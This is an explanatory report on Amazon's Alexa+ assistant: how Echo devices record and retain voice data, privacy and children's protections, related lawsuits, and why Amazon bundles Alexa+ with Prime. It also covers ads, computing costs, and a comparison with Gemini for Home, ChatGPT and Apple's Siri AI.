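The original Alexa also recorded requests, but Alexa+ collects more, mainly because people can give it more. A family that links an email account and shares a child's school schedule tells Amazon far more about itself than one that only sets timers.

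### When an Echo records

An Echo normally records only after the wake word or a button press, but the recording includes a fraction of a second from before the wake word, according to Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs*. Amazon's servers then check for the wake word again with more powerful software and end the recording if they don't detect it.

Amazon calls it a false wake when an Echo mistakes another sound, such as the name Alex, for the wake word. The US District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Granting in Part Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), from a lawsuit over the original Alexa, reports that a device checks for the wake word about 2.4 million times a month and that about one check in a million results in a false wake. That is two or three false wakes a month per device, or about 86 a year in a home with three Echos. False wakes accounted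 for about 1 in 100 recordings.

Alexa+ adds another way to record people by accident. Amazon turns on Follow Up Mode when a customer joins, which lets people continue a conversation without repeating the wake word. Amazon acknowledges that Alexa may treat a remark to someone else in the room as a follow-up request. The court's figures don't cover these mistakes. The mode stays on if the customer goes back to the original Alexa, unless they have turned it off.

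### What Amazon keeps, and for how long

The table combines the FAQ with Amazon's *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy*, which the company had updated by October 2026.

| Data | Time limit | Where customers can see or manage it |
|---|---|---|
| Voice recordings, transcripts and typed requests | None, unless the customer chooses 3 or 18 months | Alexa History, in the app, on an Echo Show or online |
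| Notes a customer asks Alexa to remember | None stated | Alexa Privacy, in the app or on an Echo Show |
| Shared documents, pictures and emails | None stated | Review Attachments, in the app or online |
| Contacts and events from a linked email account | None stated | Communication settings in the app, where customers can unlink the account |
| Orders | None stated | The Alexa app or the customer's Amazon order history |
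| Activity of other companies' smart-home devices | None, unless the customer chooses 3 or 18 months | Smart Home Device History |
| Voice ID and visual ID, which recognise a person's voice or face | 18 months without recognising the person | Settings in the app |

The 3- or 18-month retention period starts from the last request in a chat, so Amazon keeps a chat longer if someone returns to it. Customers can also choose not to save recordings. Amazon then deletes the audio after processing each request but keeps the text for 30 days after the last interaction in that chat. Voice ID stops working because it depends on saved recordings.

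Speech on Alexa.com works differently. Amazon turns it into text, deletes the audio and treats the text like a typed request.

Customers can play back each recording in Alexa History, which also shows Alexa's transcript of what the person said and its reply. It is under More and then Alexa Privacy in the app. Users of the original Alexa can also enable voice commands such as "Delete everything I said today," but Amazon's *Ask Alexa to Delete Your Voice History* says this doesn't work with Alexa+.

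### What deletion leaves behind

If a parent sends Alexa+ a school schedule, asks about it, and later deletes the conversation, Amazon may still have the schedule. If the parent deletes that too, Amazon may keep text it extracted from the schedule, a summary, and any calendar events or reminders that Alexa+ created. The parent would have to delete those separately, and Amazon doesn't promise that every extract will be deleted.

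Alexa+ can also remember preferences after the user deletes the conversation they came from. For example, if someone mentions liking Thai food and later deletes the chat, Alexa+ may still use that preference to suggest a restaurant months later.

Amazon may also keep copies that are no longer linked to the customer's account, and a copy of any request the customer reported as a problem. It can continue to use systems it has already trained on the data. Deleting recordings doesn't undo that training, so customers who object to it would need to change the setting before using Alexa+.

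### Training and human review

Amazon uses customers' interactions with Alexa to train its models to handle different accents, vocabulary and background noise. People review what the company calls an "extremely small sample" of these interactions. A reviewer might notice that Alexa gave the weather in Boston when the customer had asked about Austin.

Customers can control how Amazon uses their voice recordings for this under Manage Your Alexa Data. Amazon mentions only voice recordings in its description of the setting, so the setting may not cover typed requests.

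Amazon says it uses attachments, notes and linked email to improve its services, which may or may not include training models. Amazon's *Alexa Terms of Use* (2026) are broad enough to allow training. They define "Alexa Interactions" to include voice and other inputs, data from the devices' sensors, and information from linked services and smart-home products. In the terms, Amazon also advises people not to share sensitive personal data with Alexa if they don't want it used in these ways.

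### What other companies receive

Companies that offer services through Alexa+ can receive the content of a request, sometimes as a transcript, but not the recording. If the customer doesn't name a service, Amazon may send the request to several and use the one that seems best able to answer.

Alexa+ may also share what a customer said earlier with other services. In Amazon's example, a customer asks a music service for a holiday playlist, and Alexa+ shares details of previous conversations about snorkelling gear and beach destinations with that service. This may improve the playlist, but many people would not expect a music company to learn what they had been shopping for.

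Amazon also says it does not share "personal information" with these developers by default. Both statements can be true only if "personal information" means details such as a name or email address and excludes someone's holiday plans.

When a customer buys from another company through Alexa, Amazon may, with the customer's permission, give the seller their name, email address, phone number, shipping and billing addresses, and the last four digits of their card. Payment processors get the full card details. Customers can review permissions under Manage Skill Permissions and manage some services under Manage Alexa+ Services. Deleting data from Alexa doesn't delete another company's copy.

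### Ring and Echo cameras

According to Amazon's Alexa FAQ, the maker of a smart-home device may keep its own information, including when the maker is Amazon. Deleting Alexa's record of a Ring camera's activity therefore may not delete the footage. The FAQ doesn't give a time limit for keeping images from Ring cameras.

It is also unclear whether Ring images train Alexa's models. The definition of Alexa Interactions could cover information from a connected camera, but Amazon's examples of training involve requests and answers, not images.

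Echo displays have cameras. Some displays process images on the device to work out whether anyone is nearby or facing the screen, then send Amazon the result. Visual ID turns pictures of a person's face into a set of numbers that Alexa can use to recognise them. Deleting the visual ID also deletes the pictures used to create it.

Live View lets household members watch the feed from an Echo's camera in the Alexa app when they are out. Amazon turns it on by default on certain models. The Echo displays a symbol when the camera is streaming, but a visitor may not know what it means.

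### The option Amazon withdrew in March 2025

Until 28 March 2025, some US customers could choose a setting called Do Not Send Voice Recordings, which made their Echo convert most speech to text itself instead of sending the audio to Amazon. Amazon withdrew the setting three days before early access to Alexa+ began.

Amazon told affected customers by email that it was adding generative AI features that "rely on the processing power of Amazon's secure cloud", according to BGR's *You Can No Longer Stop Alexa From Sending Voice Recordings To Amazon*. If customers did nothing, Amazon switched them to the option that deletes recordings after processing.

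Amazon told SecurityWeek that less than 0.03% of customers used the setting. It worked only on the fourth-generation Echo Dot, the Echo Show 10 and the Echo Show 15, and only in English in the United States. The low figure partly reflects this limited availability, and doesn't show what share of the customers who could use the setting did so.

The setting also never kept all audio at home. In *Alexa Removing “Do Not Send Voice Recordings” Feature*, Tsai quoted Amazon's old help text, which listed exceptions such as voice messages and the recordings used to teach Alexa to recognize someone's voice.

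Critics objected that customers lost features if they chose the remaining option, which was not to save recordings. *Everything you say to an Alexa speaker will be sent to Amazon* (The Conversation, 2025) pointed out that this choice disables personalisation features, and *Do You Hear What I Hear?* (Jackson, 2025) drew attention to the loss of voice ID. Customers could previously keep recordings from reaching Amazon, but now had to trust the company to delete them.

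Popular Science's *Alexa is about to send everything you tell it to Amazon* argued that Amazon's record gave people little reason to trust it, but also reported that the company promised to encrypt requests on their way to its servers. Gizmodo's *Amazon will listen to all your voice recordings if you use Alexa* has a misleading headline, since software processes the recordings and people review only a small sample.

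Amazon's reason explains why requests have to reach its servers, where the large models run, but not why Amazon needs the audio. An Echo that could already turn speech into text could have sent the text to Alexa+. Amazon might answer that its servers recognise speech more accurately, or that newer speech models also use a person's tone, but neither point appears in the parts of the email that BGR quoted.

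### Children

In 2023, Amazon settled with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, over how it had handled children's Alexa recordings. Popular Science reported that Alexa and Ring had kept children's interactions for years, and put the penalties at around $30 million. Gizmodo reported $25 million, which was probably for Alexa alone, with the rest for a separate case about employees and contractors watching Ring customers' private videos.

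Amazon's main protection for children is Amazon Kids on Alexa. A parent must give permission before a child can use it, as US law requires for children under 13. Amazon Kids turns off voice purchases from Amazon and limits calls to the household, contacts the parent has chosen and, if the parent has enabled them, emergency numbers. Parents can see which services a child has used and delete recordings. Amazon removes a child's profile after 18 months without activity unless the parent opts out.

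Amazon still uses children's recordings, transcripts and typed requests to train its models. It says it does not sell children's personal information or share it with services made for children without a parent's permission.

A parent can turn on Amazon Kids for a whole device, which gives everyone who uses it the children's version. The parent can instead create a voice ID for the child, so that adults still get the ordinary assistant on the same Echo. But Alexa doesn't apply the parental controls if it fails to recognise the child, and a visiting child with no voice ID would also get the ordinary assistant. A device used only for Amazon Kids therefore offers better protection.

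### People who never agreed

One person normally sets up an Echo and accepts Amazon's terms, in which they agree "on behalf of yourself and all other persons who use Alexa under your account". On 31 March 2026, Judge Robert Lasnik of the US District Court for the Western District of Washington considered how far this agreement can bind other people in an order in *Garner v. Amazon*. The lawsuit dates from 2021 and concerns the original Alexa, but the same question applies to Alexa+.

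One plaintiff, Lorlie Tesoriero, lived with a device her husband had apparently bought and set up. Amazon argued that the terms covered her too. Lasnik disagreed because Tesoriero was suing under wiretap laws, which apply whatever the contract says, and because using a device someone else bought doesn't imply knowing what the buyer agreed to. Another plaintiff lost on this point because he had bought the device with his wife and authorised her to set it up for both of them.

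Lasnik then separated deliberate requests from false wakes. Someone who gives Alexa a command consents to having it recorded, since the device can't work otherwise. But a false wake can capture a conversation between people who meant to speak only to each other. Tesoriero's state-law claim can therefore go ahead for false wakes that happened before she sued. It can't cover later ones, because she knew about false wakes by then and continued to live with and use the device, which the judge treated as consent.

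Claims by two other household members can proceed under Florida and Maryland law, and all three can pursue federal claims over false wakes. Lasnik has not found that Amazon broke any of these laws. Under Washington law, the court would have to examine the recordings one by one, because unintelligible fragments may not count as private conversations.

The ruling doesn't cover guests. A guest who has never used the Echo has even less connection to Amazon's terms than Tesoriero did. But they would struggle to show that a false wake recorded them, because the recordings appear in the host's account. The simplest protection is the button that disconnects the microphones and turns on a red light.

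These three claims belong to individuals. MLex's *Alexa users get one class certified in US privacy suit against Amazon* (2025) reported that the judge refused to let people who had not registered a device sue as a group for damages under state wiretap laws, partly because they had no method for counting each person's unauthorised recordings. He allowed registered users to sue as a group under Washington's consumer protection law, but dismissed that claim in March 2026. He found that Amazon had disclosed most of the practices and that the plaintiffs had offered no evidence that they had read the disclosures they called misleading. The plaintiffs asked him to reinstate the claim, and Amazon opposed the request on 15 May, according to Law360's *Garner et al v. Amazon.com Inc et al* (2021).

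### Voiceprints, faces and the new limits on lawsuits

*Wilcosky v. Amazon*, a case in Illinois, could cost Amazon more. State law there requires companies to get written permission before they collect a voiceprint, a digital model of someone's voice. The plaintiffs say Amazon's voice ID feature created voiceprints without that permission, which Amazon denies.

In November 2025, a federal judge let the case proceed on behalf of everyone in Illinois for whom Amazon had created a voiceprint since June 2014. Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* (2025) put the group at 1.2 million people. The law sets damages of $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. If Amazon lost and owed each person for one negligent violation, it would pay $1.2 billion.

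In March 2026, an appeals court declined to hear Amazon's challenge to the group claim. Levine (2025) reported in *Amazon Alexa Voice ID BIPA Lawsuit* that the case was still unsettled on 7 October, with a second round of mediation scheduled for the 29th.

Ring's Familiar Faces feature can store facial data from anyone who comes into view, according to *Ring has been collecting visitor's facial biometrics without consent* (Hale, 2026). In a similar complaint, a proposed class action accuses Amazon of collecting this data from passersby without their consent. The claims were unproven and the case had not settled as of 20 June, according to *Amazon Ring 'Familiar Faces' Facial Recognition Class Action* (Levine, 2026). The suit concerns Ring's cameras rather than Alexa+, but many households use the two together.

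Customers will find it harder to bring such cases. In August 2026, Amazon changed its general conditions of use to prohibit class actions and send most legal claims to private arbitration instead of court (Law360, *Amazon Revives Arbitration Clause, Bars Class Actions*). The Alexa terms refer disputes to those conditions and limit Amazon's liability for any claim about Alexa to $50, unless the law requires otherwise.

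TechSpot's *Amazon makes it harder for customers to sue* (2026) reported that Amazon emailed customers about the change on the day it took effect and treats continued use of any of its services as acceptance. By Lasnik's reasoning, someone who merely lives with an Echo might not be bound by the new conditions. But many people in a customer's household have their own Amazon accounts, and Amazon could argue that they accepted the conditions by shopping there.

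## Why does Amazon include Alexa+ in Prime?

Few people would be likely to pay separately for Alexa+, but it may encourage members to keep paying for Prime, and it gives Amazon a new place to sell products and advertising. Amazon's financial results don't show whether this income covers the assistant's costs, because they combine Alexa+ with much larger businesses.

### Alexa+ alone costs more than Prime

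Alexa+ costs $239.88 for twelve months without Prime. Amazon charges $14.99 a month or $139 a year for Prime in the United States, and offers cheaper memberships with the same benefits to some groups.

| Plan | Monthly price | Lowest cost for 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Alexa+ without Prime | $19.99 | $239.88 |
| Prime, paid monthly | $14.99 | $179.88 |
| Prime, paid annually | – | $139 |
| Prime for students and people aged 18 to 24 | $7.49 | $69, paid annually |
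| Prime Access, for people on qualifying government assistance | $6.99 | $83.88 |

Someone who wants only the assistant still saves $100.88 a year by joining Prime instead of subscribing to Alexa+ separately. Prime is also $5 cheaper for a single month. Economists call the separate subscription a dominated option, because Prime costs less and includes everything in it. Most buyers are therefore choosing between joining Prime and using the free chat.

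The $19.99 monthly price can be useful to Amazon even if hardly anyone pays it. GeekWire interpreted it as a way to "reinforce the market value" of what Prime members get for free. A member who sees that price may feel that Prime now includes a service worth about $240 a year. But the price is weak evidence of what people would pay, since almost nobody has a reason to pay it.

Amazon originally planned to charge for the new assistant. Kanebridge News' *Alexa Is in Millions of Households—and Amazon Is Losing Billions*, a republished Wall Street Journal investigation from July 2024, describes a team set up to create a paid Alexa. One person who had worked on it said some colleagues doubted that customers wanted another subscription on top of Netflix, Spotify and Prime. Some also worried that the product wasn't good enough to pay for. Including Alexa+ in Prime avoids asking members to buy another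 subscription, but Amazon then can't use sales of Alexa+ to find out how much they value it.

### Keeping people in Prime

Rausch told GeekWire that the benefit was for people who use AI tools but can't or don't want to pay for a separate subscription. He gave the example of students who switch between chatbots when they reach the limit of each free version. A student can get Alexa+ without a usage cap, along with the rest of Prime, for $69 a year.

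Even if Alexa+ caused the higher sign-up rates that Jassy reported, Amazon may not have many new members left to gain. GeekWire cited an estimate by Consumer Intelligence Research Partners that more than 200 million people in the United States already have Prime, well over half the population. Alexa+ could still help Amazon if it makes existing members less likely to cancel.

Including Alexa+ in Prime might also make a price rise easier to accept. Money Talks News' *Prime Still Costs $139. But Here Are 6 Perks Amazon Took Away* (2026) reports that the annual price has not changed since February 2022, but that Amazon has turned several benefits into paid extras. For example, members now need a $4.99-a-month add-on to watch Prime Video without ads or in 4K. Alexa+ is a substantial addition to a membership that had been losing benefits.

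Fox Business' *Amazon Prime members brace for sticker shock* (2025) reported that Doug Anmuth, an analyst at J.P. Morgan, thought Amazon could raise Prime's price in 2026, and that a $20 increase could bring in $3 billion without losing many members. Amazon had not raised the price by 1 October 2026. But if Anmuth was right that members would tolerate an increase, few of them were close to cancelling, so adding Alexa+ would have prevented few cancellations.

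### Rufus becomes Alexa for Shopping

Amazon originally sold Echo speakers cheaply to get people to shop more, but voice shopping never grew much. In 2024 an Amazon spokeswoman told the Journal that more than half of Echo owners had shopped with the device, but would not say how much they bought or how often. Former employees on the Alexa shopping team said the sales were not significant.

Alexa+ makes voice shopping more practical. PPC Land gives the example of a customer who wants a $200 vacuum cleaner for $100. Alexa+ can buy it automatically when the price drops to $100, even in the middle of the night. Such features may have contributed to the rise Amazon reported in purchases on devices.

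Amazon has published larger numbers for Rufus, a separate shopping assistant that it introduced in its store in early 2024. Rufus answered questions such as whether a jacket was machine washable. Jassy told analysts in April that Rufus's monthly users had risen 115% in a year, according to Modern Retail's *Amazon says its AI shopping assistant is gaining traction* (2026). Amazon had earlier said that 300 million customers used Rufus in 2025 and that it helped produce extra sales at an annual rate of nearly $12 billion.

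Amazon also says that customers who use Rufus are 60% more likely to complete a purchase. The chatbot may not cause much of that difference, since someone who asks how to wash a jacket is probably already thinking of buying it. The $12 billion figure is more relevant because Amazon describes those sales as additional, but it depends on how well the company estimated what people would have bought without Rufus, and neither figure measures Alexa+.

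On 13 May 2026, Amazon changed the name of Rufus to Alexa for Shopping. Amazon Ads' *Agentic shopping is here. What does that mean for advertisers?* (2026) describes the result as a single experience combining Rufus and Alexa+. But MediaPost's *Amazon Shifts Strategy, Replaces Rufus With Alexa Shopping Agent* reports that the change was mainly to the branding and interface, and that Rufus technology still did some of the underlying work.

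Alexa+ is also connected to Alexa for Shopping. According to EMARKETER's *Amazon unifies Alexa+ and Rufus under new ‘Alexa for Shopping’ brand*, a student can plan a science project with an Echo and later ask Alexa in the Amazon app to add the materials to a cart. But Alexa+ is still the assistant for running the home, while Alexa for Shopping works in Amazon's store.

The name change makes later growth harder to interpret. Bloomberg's *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push* (2026) reported that people had to click an icon to open Rufus, whereas the new assistant appears by default in the store's search bar. Some people will now use it without looking for it.

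Alexa for Shopping doesn't require Prime or an Echo (PPC Land, 2026), so Amazon can use AI to sell more products without requiring a membership. Shopping helps explain why Amazon wants people to use Alexa, but not why it reserves the full version on Echo speakers for people who pay.

### Advertising inside the conversation

Amazon's advertising business took in $68.6 billion in 2025, so a 1% increase would add $686 million a year. When Amazon released Alexa+ to all US users, it had not explained how ads would appear in the assistant, according to PPC Land.

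By June 2026, Amazon Ads was offering two ad formats. Alexa+ Conversational Ads appear when relevant to what a customer is discussing. If someone says "show me mirrorless cameras", a sponsored camera can appear among the results, and the customer can ask about it or tell Alexa to add it to the cart. Amazon automatically enrolls companies that already buy sponsored ads in this format. Prime Video Sponsored Tiles promote films and shows on some Echo displays when people ask what to watch.

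Jassy told analysts in April that assistants create several opportunities to show products while narrowing down what a person wants, and that some of those products will be sponsored. Nearly 20% of shoppers who interacted with a sponsored prompt in Rufus continued the conversation about that brand. That figure includes only people who had already responded to an ad, so it doesn't show how many people found the ads useful.

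Amazon Ads uses the example of a parent who asks for the best lamp for a child's room. An advertiser would pay to reach that parent because they have just described what they want, but the paid recommendation may not be the best lamp. On a screen, people can compare the sponsored lamp with others. A spoken answer may include only one or two products, which makes each place more valuable to advertisers and a poor recommendation more annoying to the customer.

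The Journal reported that Amazon previously limited ads on smart speakers because the ads bothered users. If ads make people use Alexa+ less, Amazon could lose some of the loyalty to Prime that it hoped to gain.

Advertising may also help explain why Amazon made Alexa+ free on Fire TV without Prime in August 2026, a change covered in *Fire TV users pick Alexa's top result 40% more often with Alexa+* (Rijo, 2026). If viewers accept the first suggestion more often, film studios and streaming services should be willing to pay more for that position. Fire TV already shows ads, so Amazon can earn money from viewers who never join Prime.

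Amazon's ad revenue was $19.64 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 11% from a year earlier (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon ad revenue growth drops to 11%*). Prime Day's move to June reduced the growth rate. The revenue figure covers all of Amazon's advertising, so it doesn't show how much Alexa+ contributed.

### Devices, commissions and the cloud

Alexa+ gives people a reason to buy a new Echo, especially one with a screen. Amazon announced five more Alexa devices in October 2026, including a 16-inch display and a bedside clock. But the Journal reported that Amazon generally sold Echo and other devices at or below what they cost to make. Selling more at those prices would bring little or no profit unless customers then spent money on something else.

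Ring is a better example of how devices can make money. More than half of the people who bought its video doorbells also bought a security subscription, according to the Journal. The Ring features of Alexa+ also require a subscription, so including Alexa+ in Prime may lead some households to pay for one.

Amazon could also take a commission on orders that people place with other companies through Alexa+. A hypothetical 5% commission on a $40 takeout order would bring in $2. To earn money from a free restaurant reservation, Amazon would have to charge the restaurant or the booking service a fee. This income would depend on people regularly using Alexa+ for such tasks and on Alexa+ getting the orders right.

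Alexa+ may also help sell Amazon's cloud services. AWS has promoted it as an example of what Bedrock can support, which shows companies considering Bedrock that it can handle an assistant with tens of millions of customers. The cloud business earned $17.8 billion of Amazon's $28.1 billion operating profit in the third quarter of 2026, so winning a few more large customers could be worth a lot.

Amazon said the number of tokens processed through Bedrock had grown nearly 17-fold in a year. Most of that growth probably has causes other than Alexa+, such as companies' demand for AI agents and the arrival of OpenAI's models. Alexa+ would also be a useful example for AWS if Amazon sold it separately, so the cloud business is at most a small part of the reason to include it in Prime.

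### More than $25 billion in losses

Amazon's devices business lost more than $25 billion between 2017 and 2021, according to internal documents seen by The Wall Street Journal. It lost more than $5 billion in 2018 and more than $6 billion in 2019. The business also included Kindle readers, Fire TV and Ring, some of which made money, so the figures don't show how much Alexa alone lost.

For years Amazon justified these losses with an internal measure called downstream impact, an estimate of what customers spend elsewhere at Amazon after they get a product. This made sense for the Kindle, since people who buy one usually buy ebooks afterward. It worked less well for the Echo. If a customer bought an Echo and a Fire TV Stick and then joined Prime, the Echo and Fire TV teams could each claim part of the same membership fee.

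A team could easily make the same mistake with Alexa+. Suppose 100 members use it and all of them renew Prime for $139. The team could credit Alexa+ with $13,900 of revenue. But if 98 of those members would have renewed anyway, Alexa+ was responsible for only $278.

After becoming chief executive in 2021, Jassy often asked device teams to show how they would make a profit without counting the spending their products led to elsewhere at Amazon. Including Alexa+ in Prime departs from that approach, because most of the possible benefits would go to other parts of the company. Amazon's spokeswoman said the devices division had built many profitable businesses, and that Amazon would continue to judge businesses partly by how they helped others grow.

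The Journal's figures end in 2021. Amazon's public results don't update them, because the company reports profits only for North America, its international business and AWS, not for devices separately.

### What unlimited use might cost

Each request to Alexa+ uses computing power, so a member who talks to it all day costs Amazon more than one who only sets a timer. Amazon doesn't report its cost per request in its financial results, but the public prices for its Ergo model allow a rough estimate.

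At about 0.31 cents per run with a 3,000-token prompt, serving a household that makes 20 requests a day, each needing two runs, would cost about $46 a year. Prompt caching cut costs by 41% to 80% in the tests by Lumer and colleagues, which would reduce the annual cost to between $9 and $27.

If Prime fees were pure profit and Alexa+ brought in no other money, it would break even at the lower cost by keeping about 7 of every 100 households that use it from leaving Prime. At the higher cost, it would have to keep about 19. The cost of delivery and video raises these numbers, while extra shopping and advertising lower them. Claude may cost more than Ergo, and a small Nova model may cost less. Even so, fractions of a cent add up to a noticeable share of a $139 membership.

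Unlimited access also attracts users who are expensive to serve. The students Rausch mentioned, who keep reaching the limits of free chatbots, use AI heavily and can join Prime at half price. Someone who uploads long documents to Alexa.com every day could easily cost Amazon far more than the household in the example.

When chips are scarce, running Alexa+ for Prime members can also mean giving up sales to cloud customers. D'Innocenzio (2026), in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*, reported that the company expected to spend $220 billion on capital projects in 2026, largely on AI data centers. Jassy said cloud customers were "gobbling" up new capacity almost as fast as Amazon installed it.

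Investors were already worried about the spending. Amazon's free cash flow, the money left after it pays for its operations and investments, was negative $42.4 billion over the 12 months to September 2026. Most of that investment has little to do with Alexa+.

### Analysts disagree about the business case

MarketBeat called the bundle a "strategic masterstroke" and described Alexa+ as a loss leader, a product sold below cost to attract customers to a company's other products. It argued that giving away something competitors charge about $240 a year for makes Prime seem much more valuable. That may be true for members who were going to buy a chatbot subscription, but those who only want to control their lights don't gain $240 of value, and Amazon still has to pay to process their requests.

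Forrester's *Six Ways That Prime Fuels Amazon’s Retail Growth* describes Amazon's devices as a gateway to shopping with Prime, and says that Prime makes people buy more often and spend more over time. If so, Alexa+ could be profitable even if it persuaded only a few people to keep Prime, because each of them would bring in more than the membership fee. But keen Amazon shoppers are also more likely to join Prime, so some of their extra spending would have happened without Prime.

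The analyst Justin Post was more doubtful in June 2024, when Amazon still planned to charge for the new Alexa. Fortune (2024) reported that he worried free alternatives, including ChatGPT, Siri and the original Alexa, could draw customers away. Post remained positive about Amazon as a whole and saw the plan as a sign that the company was committed to improving Alexa's finances.

Including Alexa+ in Prime answers Post's objection about price, at least for members. He also thought AI might be more useful on a computer or phone than on a home speaker, and a lower price doesn't change that. Amazon has since put Alexa+ in a browser and improved the phone app. In both places, it competes directly with chatbots people already use.

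## How does Alexa+ compare with Gemini, ChatGPT and Siri?

Alexa+ is further along in its rollout to American homes than Google's or Apple's new assistants, but ChatGPT and Gemini have far more users, mostly on phones and computers. When Amazon released Alexa+ to all US users in February 2026, Google's replacement for its speaker assistant was in early access and Apple had not released its rebuilt Siri. By December, Apple had released the new Siri as a beta, and Google's assistant had improved but was still in early access. Reviewers have not established which of the four is most reliable.

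### The rivals in February 2026

In autumn 2025, Google began replacing Google Assistant on speakers and displays with Gemini for Home. The basic version was free, and a subscription starting at $10 a month added extras such as Gemini Live, a mode for longer conversations.

People could already talk to ChatGPT through its phone app, either free with usage limits or for $20 a month with higher limits. OpenAI had started connecting it to outside apps in October 2025, with Booking.com, Expedia and Spotify among the first. OpenAI did not sell a speaker, but two weeks after the Alexa+ release, MacRumors' *Jony Ive's First OpenAI Device Will Be Smart Speaker With Camera* (2026) relayed a report that one was due in early 2027.

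Apple was furthest behind. Its improved Siri had missed two planned releases, and AppleInsider called the arrival of Alexa+ "somewhat sobering" for the company. Reports at the time suggested that the new Siri would arrive in an iPhone update in March or April but that Apple's engineers doubted it would be ready, and it did not come out until September.

In a joint statement with Apple on 12 January, Google (2026) announced that the next Apple Foundation Models, which power Apple's AI features, would be based on Gemini. Google would therefore supply the technology for a competitor to its own assistant, much as Anthropic supplies models to Amazon.

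### Google's long goodbye to Assistant

Amazon took about ten months to move Alexa+ from early access to general release in the United States. Google has taken longer. *I replaced Google Assistant with Gemini across my smart home* (Grush, 2026) still described Gemini for Home as in early access on 3 December 2026, more than a year after early access began. *Google Assistant will stop working on smart speakers and displays* (Schenck, 2026) reports that switching to Gemini will be optional until 2 August 2027, when it replaces Assistant on all home devices.

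Google Home users who switch to Gemini can't go back, and the upgrade applies to the whole household at once, so nobody can try it on one speaker first. Amazon pushed its upgrade harder, switching many Prime members to Alexa+ without asking, but it lets them return to the original Alexa.

Gemini for Home runs on every speaker Google has made, including the original Google Home from 2016, though that model and two others can't run Gemini Live. Alexa+ doesn't work on several early Echo devices, including the first Echo and the first Echo Dot.

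The switch has caused more problems on speakers from other makers. Google says they will all get the core features, but Grush's Lenovo and JBL displays had not received them after the household switched. The JBL kept a reduced version of Assistant, which could still control home devices but failed more often at searches. Grush advised Sonos owners to wait, because the switch can break Sonos's own voice commands.

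Early users of Gemini for Home had complaints much like those about Alexa+. TechRadar's *‘I just hope this all gets fixed soon’* reported anger over "missing and broken features". *Gemini for Home gets faster responses, smoother chats* (Keverenge, 2026) reported that in late November Google finished speeding up common smart-home commands and fixed faults with follow-up requests and with stopping music. Grush found that even old Google speakers had "improved dramatically" after that month's updates. This is one person's judgment a few days after a fix, but Grush had lived with the earlier version.

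### Siri arrives in September

Apple (2026) announced the new version, Siri AI, on 8 June. It can search a person's messages, emails and photos, answer questions from the web, respond to what is on the screen and take actions in apps. Apple released it on 14 September and added more languages on 26 October.

It runs on the iPhone 15 Pro, the iPhone 16 and later models, and on many recent iPads and Macs. Someone with an older iPhone has to buy a new one to use it, whereas many people could get Alexa+ on an Echo speaker they had owned for years.

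*Apple’s Foundation Models Will Be Gemini* collects press reports, which Apple and Google have not confirmed, that Apple would pay about $1 billion a year for a modified Gemini model with 1.2 trillion parameters and would fine-tune Google's models itself. Siri AI and Gemini for Home may therefore give different answers despite their shared origin.

In June, no Apple TV box or HomePod, Apple's smart speaker, could run Siri AI, according to iThinkDifferent's *tvOS 27 Beta 2 Code Confirms Siri AI Is Coming*. The Next Web's *Apple’s new smart home hardware has been finished for months* reported that Apple was holding some of the replacements until the software was ready.

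Apple's main new device is HomeView, a seven-inch display for a table or wall. Levytam (2026) reports in *Apple HomeView Smart Display Now Available for $299* that it went on sale in the United States and six other countries on 13 November for $299, with Siri AI still in beta. Apple also advertises Siri AI for a new HomePod mini and Apple TV.

Amazon's Echo Show 8 costs $199.99 and Google's Nest Hub $99.99, according to The Straits Times' *Apple brings AI-powered Siri home with US$299 HomeView hub* (2026). For a Prime member, the Echo is $99 cheaper than Apple's $299 HomeView. But someone who would have to join Prime to get Alexa+ would pay $338.99 in the first year for the Echo and an annual membership, so an iPhone owner who doesn't want Prime's other benefits would spend less on HomeView.

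### ChatGPT and the speaker that moves

iPhone users can now also use ChatGPT through the new Siri app, which opens with Siri but lets them switch to ChatGPT (Mendes, 2026, *Siri AI app lets users easily switch between Siri and ChatGPT*).

Reports about OpenAI's speaker became more detailed over the year. Constantin's *OpenAI’s first Jony Ive device is a screen-free speaker* (2026) relayed Bloomberg's description of a battery-powered speaker with a camera and parts that move on their own. Ive, formerly Apple's chief designer, is working on it with OpenAI. It would run on OpenAI's GPT-Live, according to iClarified's *OpenAI Developing Movable Smart Speaker to Challenge Apple in the Home* (2026). Free Press Journal's *What Is OpenAI's First-Ever Hardware Device?* reported a price above $300 and a possible 2027 launch. All of this comes from leaks, so the details could change.

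The table shows what each company offered in the United States. "Home devices" means speakers, displays and television hardware.

| Assistant | February 2026 | December 2026 | Models | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexa+ | General release on home devices, phones and the web | The same, and free on Fire TV | Amazon Nova and Claude | Free with Prime, otherwise $19.99 a month; limited free chat |
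| Gemini for Home | Early access on home devices | Early access on all Google speakers and some from other makers | Gemini | Basic version free; some features need a subscription |
| ChatGPT | Phones and the web, with voice | The same, and through the Siri app; speaker reported for 2027 | OpenAI's GPT models | Free with limits; $20 a month for the Plus plan in February |
| Siri | Old version only | Siri AI, in beta, on recent Apple devices and HomeView | Apple models based on Gemini | Included with the device |

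### Lights, locks and third-party gadgets

Alexa+ and Gemini for Home both work with many of the devices their predecessors supported, but keeping those devices working can be difficult. Most of Grush's cheap, generic gadgets kept working after the move to Gemini, but one smart plug stopped responding. Consumer Reports' tester had a similar problem with a motorised curtain, which Alexa+ took weeks to recognise.

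Apple has less to build on, having sold home products for about a decade without major success. In a Reuters report that The Straits Times republished, analysts said one of its main hurdles was making its devices work with other companies' gadgets. HomeView can control locks, thermostats, lights, blinds and cameras if they support HomeKit, Apple's system for connecting home devices. Apple has also helped LG and Schneider Electric design doorbells, cameras and thermostats. A household that bought its lights for Alexa would need to check that each one supports HomeKit before switching to Apple.

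The first apps OpenAI connected to ChatGPT were for travel, music, design, courses and property, not for running a home. OpenAI's planned speaker would put ChatGPT in the same rooms as an Echo, but published descriptions cover the speaker's shape and sensors more than which locks or lamps it could control.

Alexa+ probably has its clearest advantage over ChatGPT and Siri here. Its advantage over Google is smaller because Google also has years of compatible devices, and its speakers have responded faster to the most common commands since November.

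### Finding the restaurant and booking it

Alexa+ and Siri AI are each good at the parts of a task that their maker's other products make easy. In one of Apple's examples, Siri AI finds a friend's restaurant recommendation in the user's messages. Alexa+ can book the table through OpenTable, but it has no comparable access to the messages on an iPhone.

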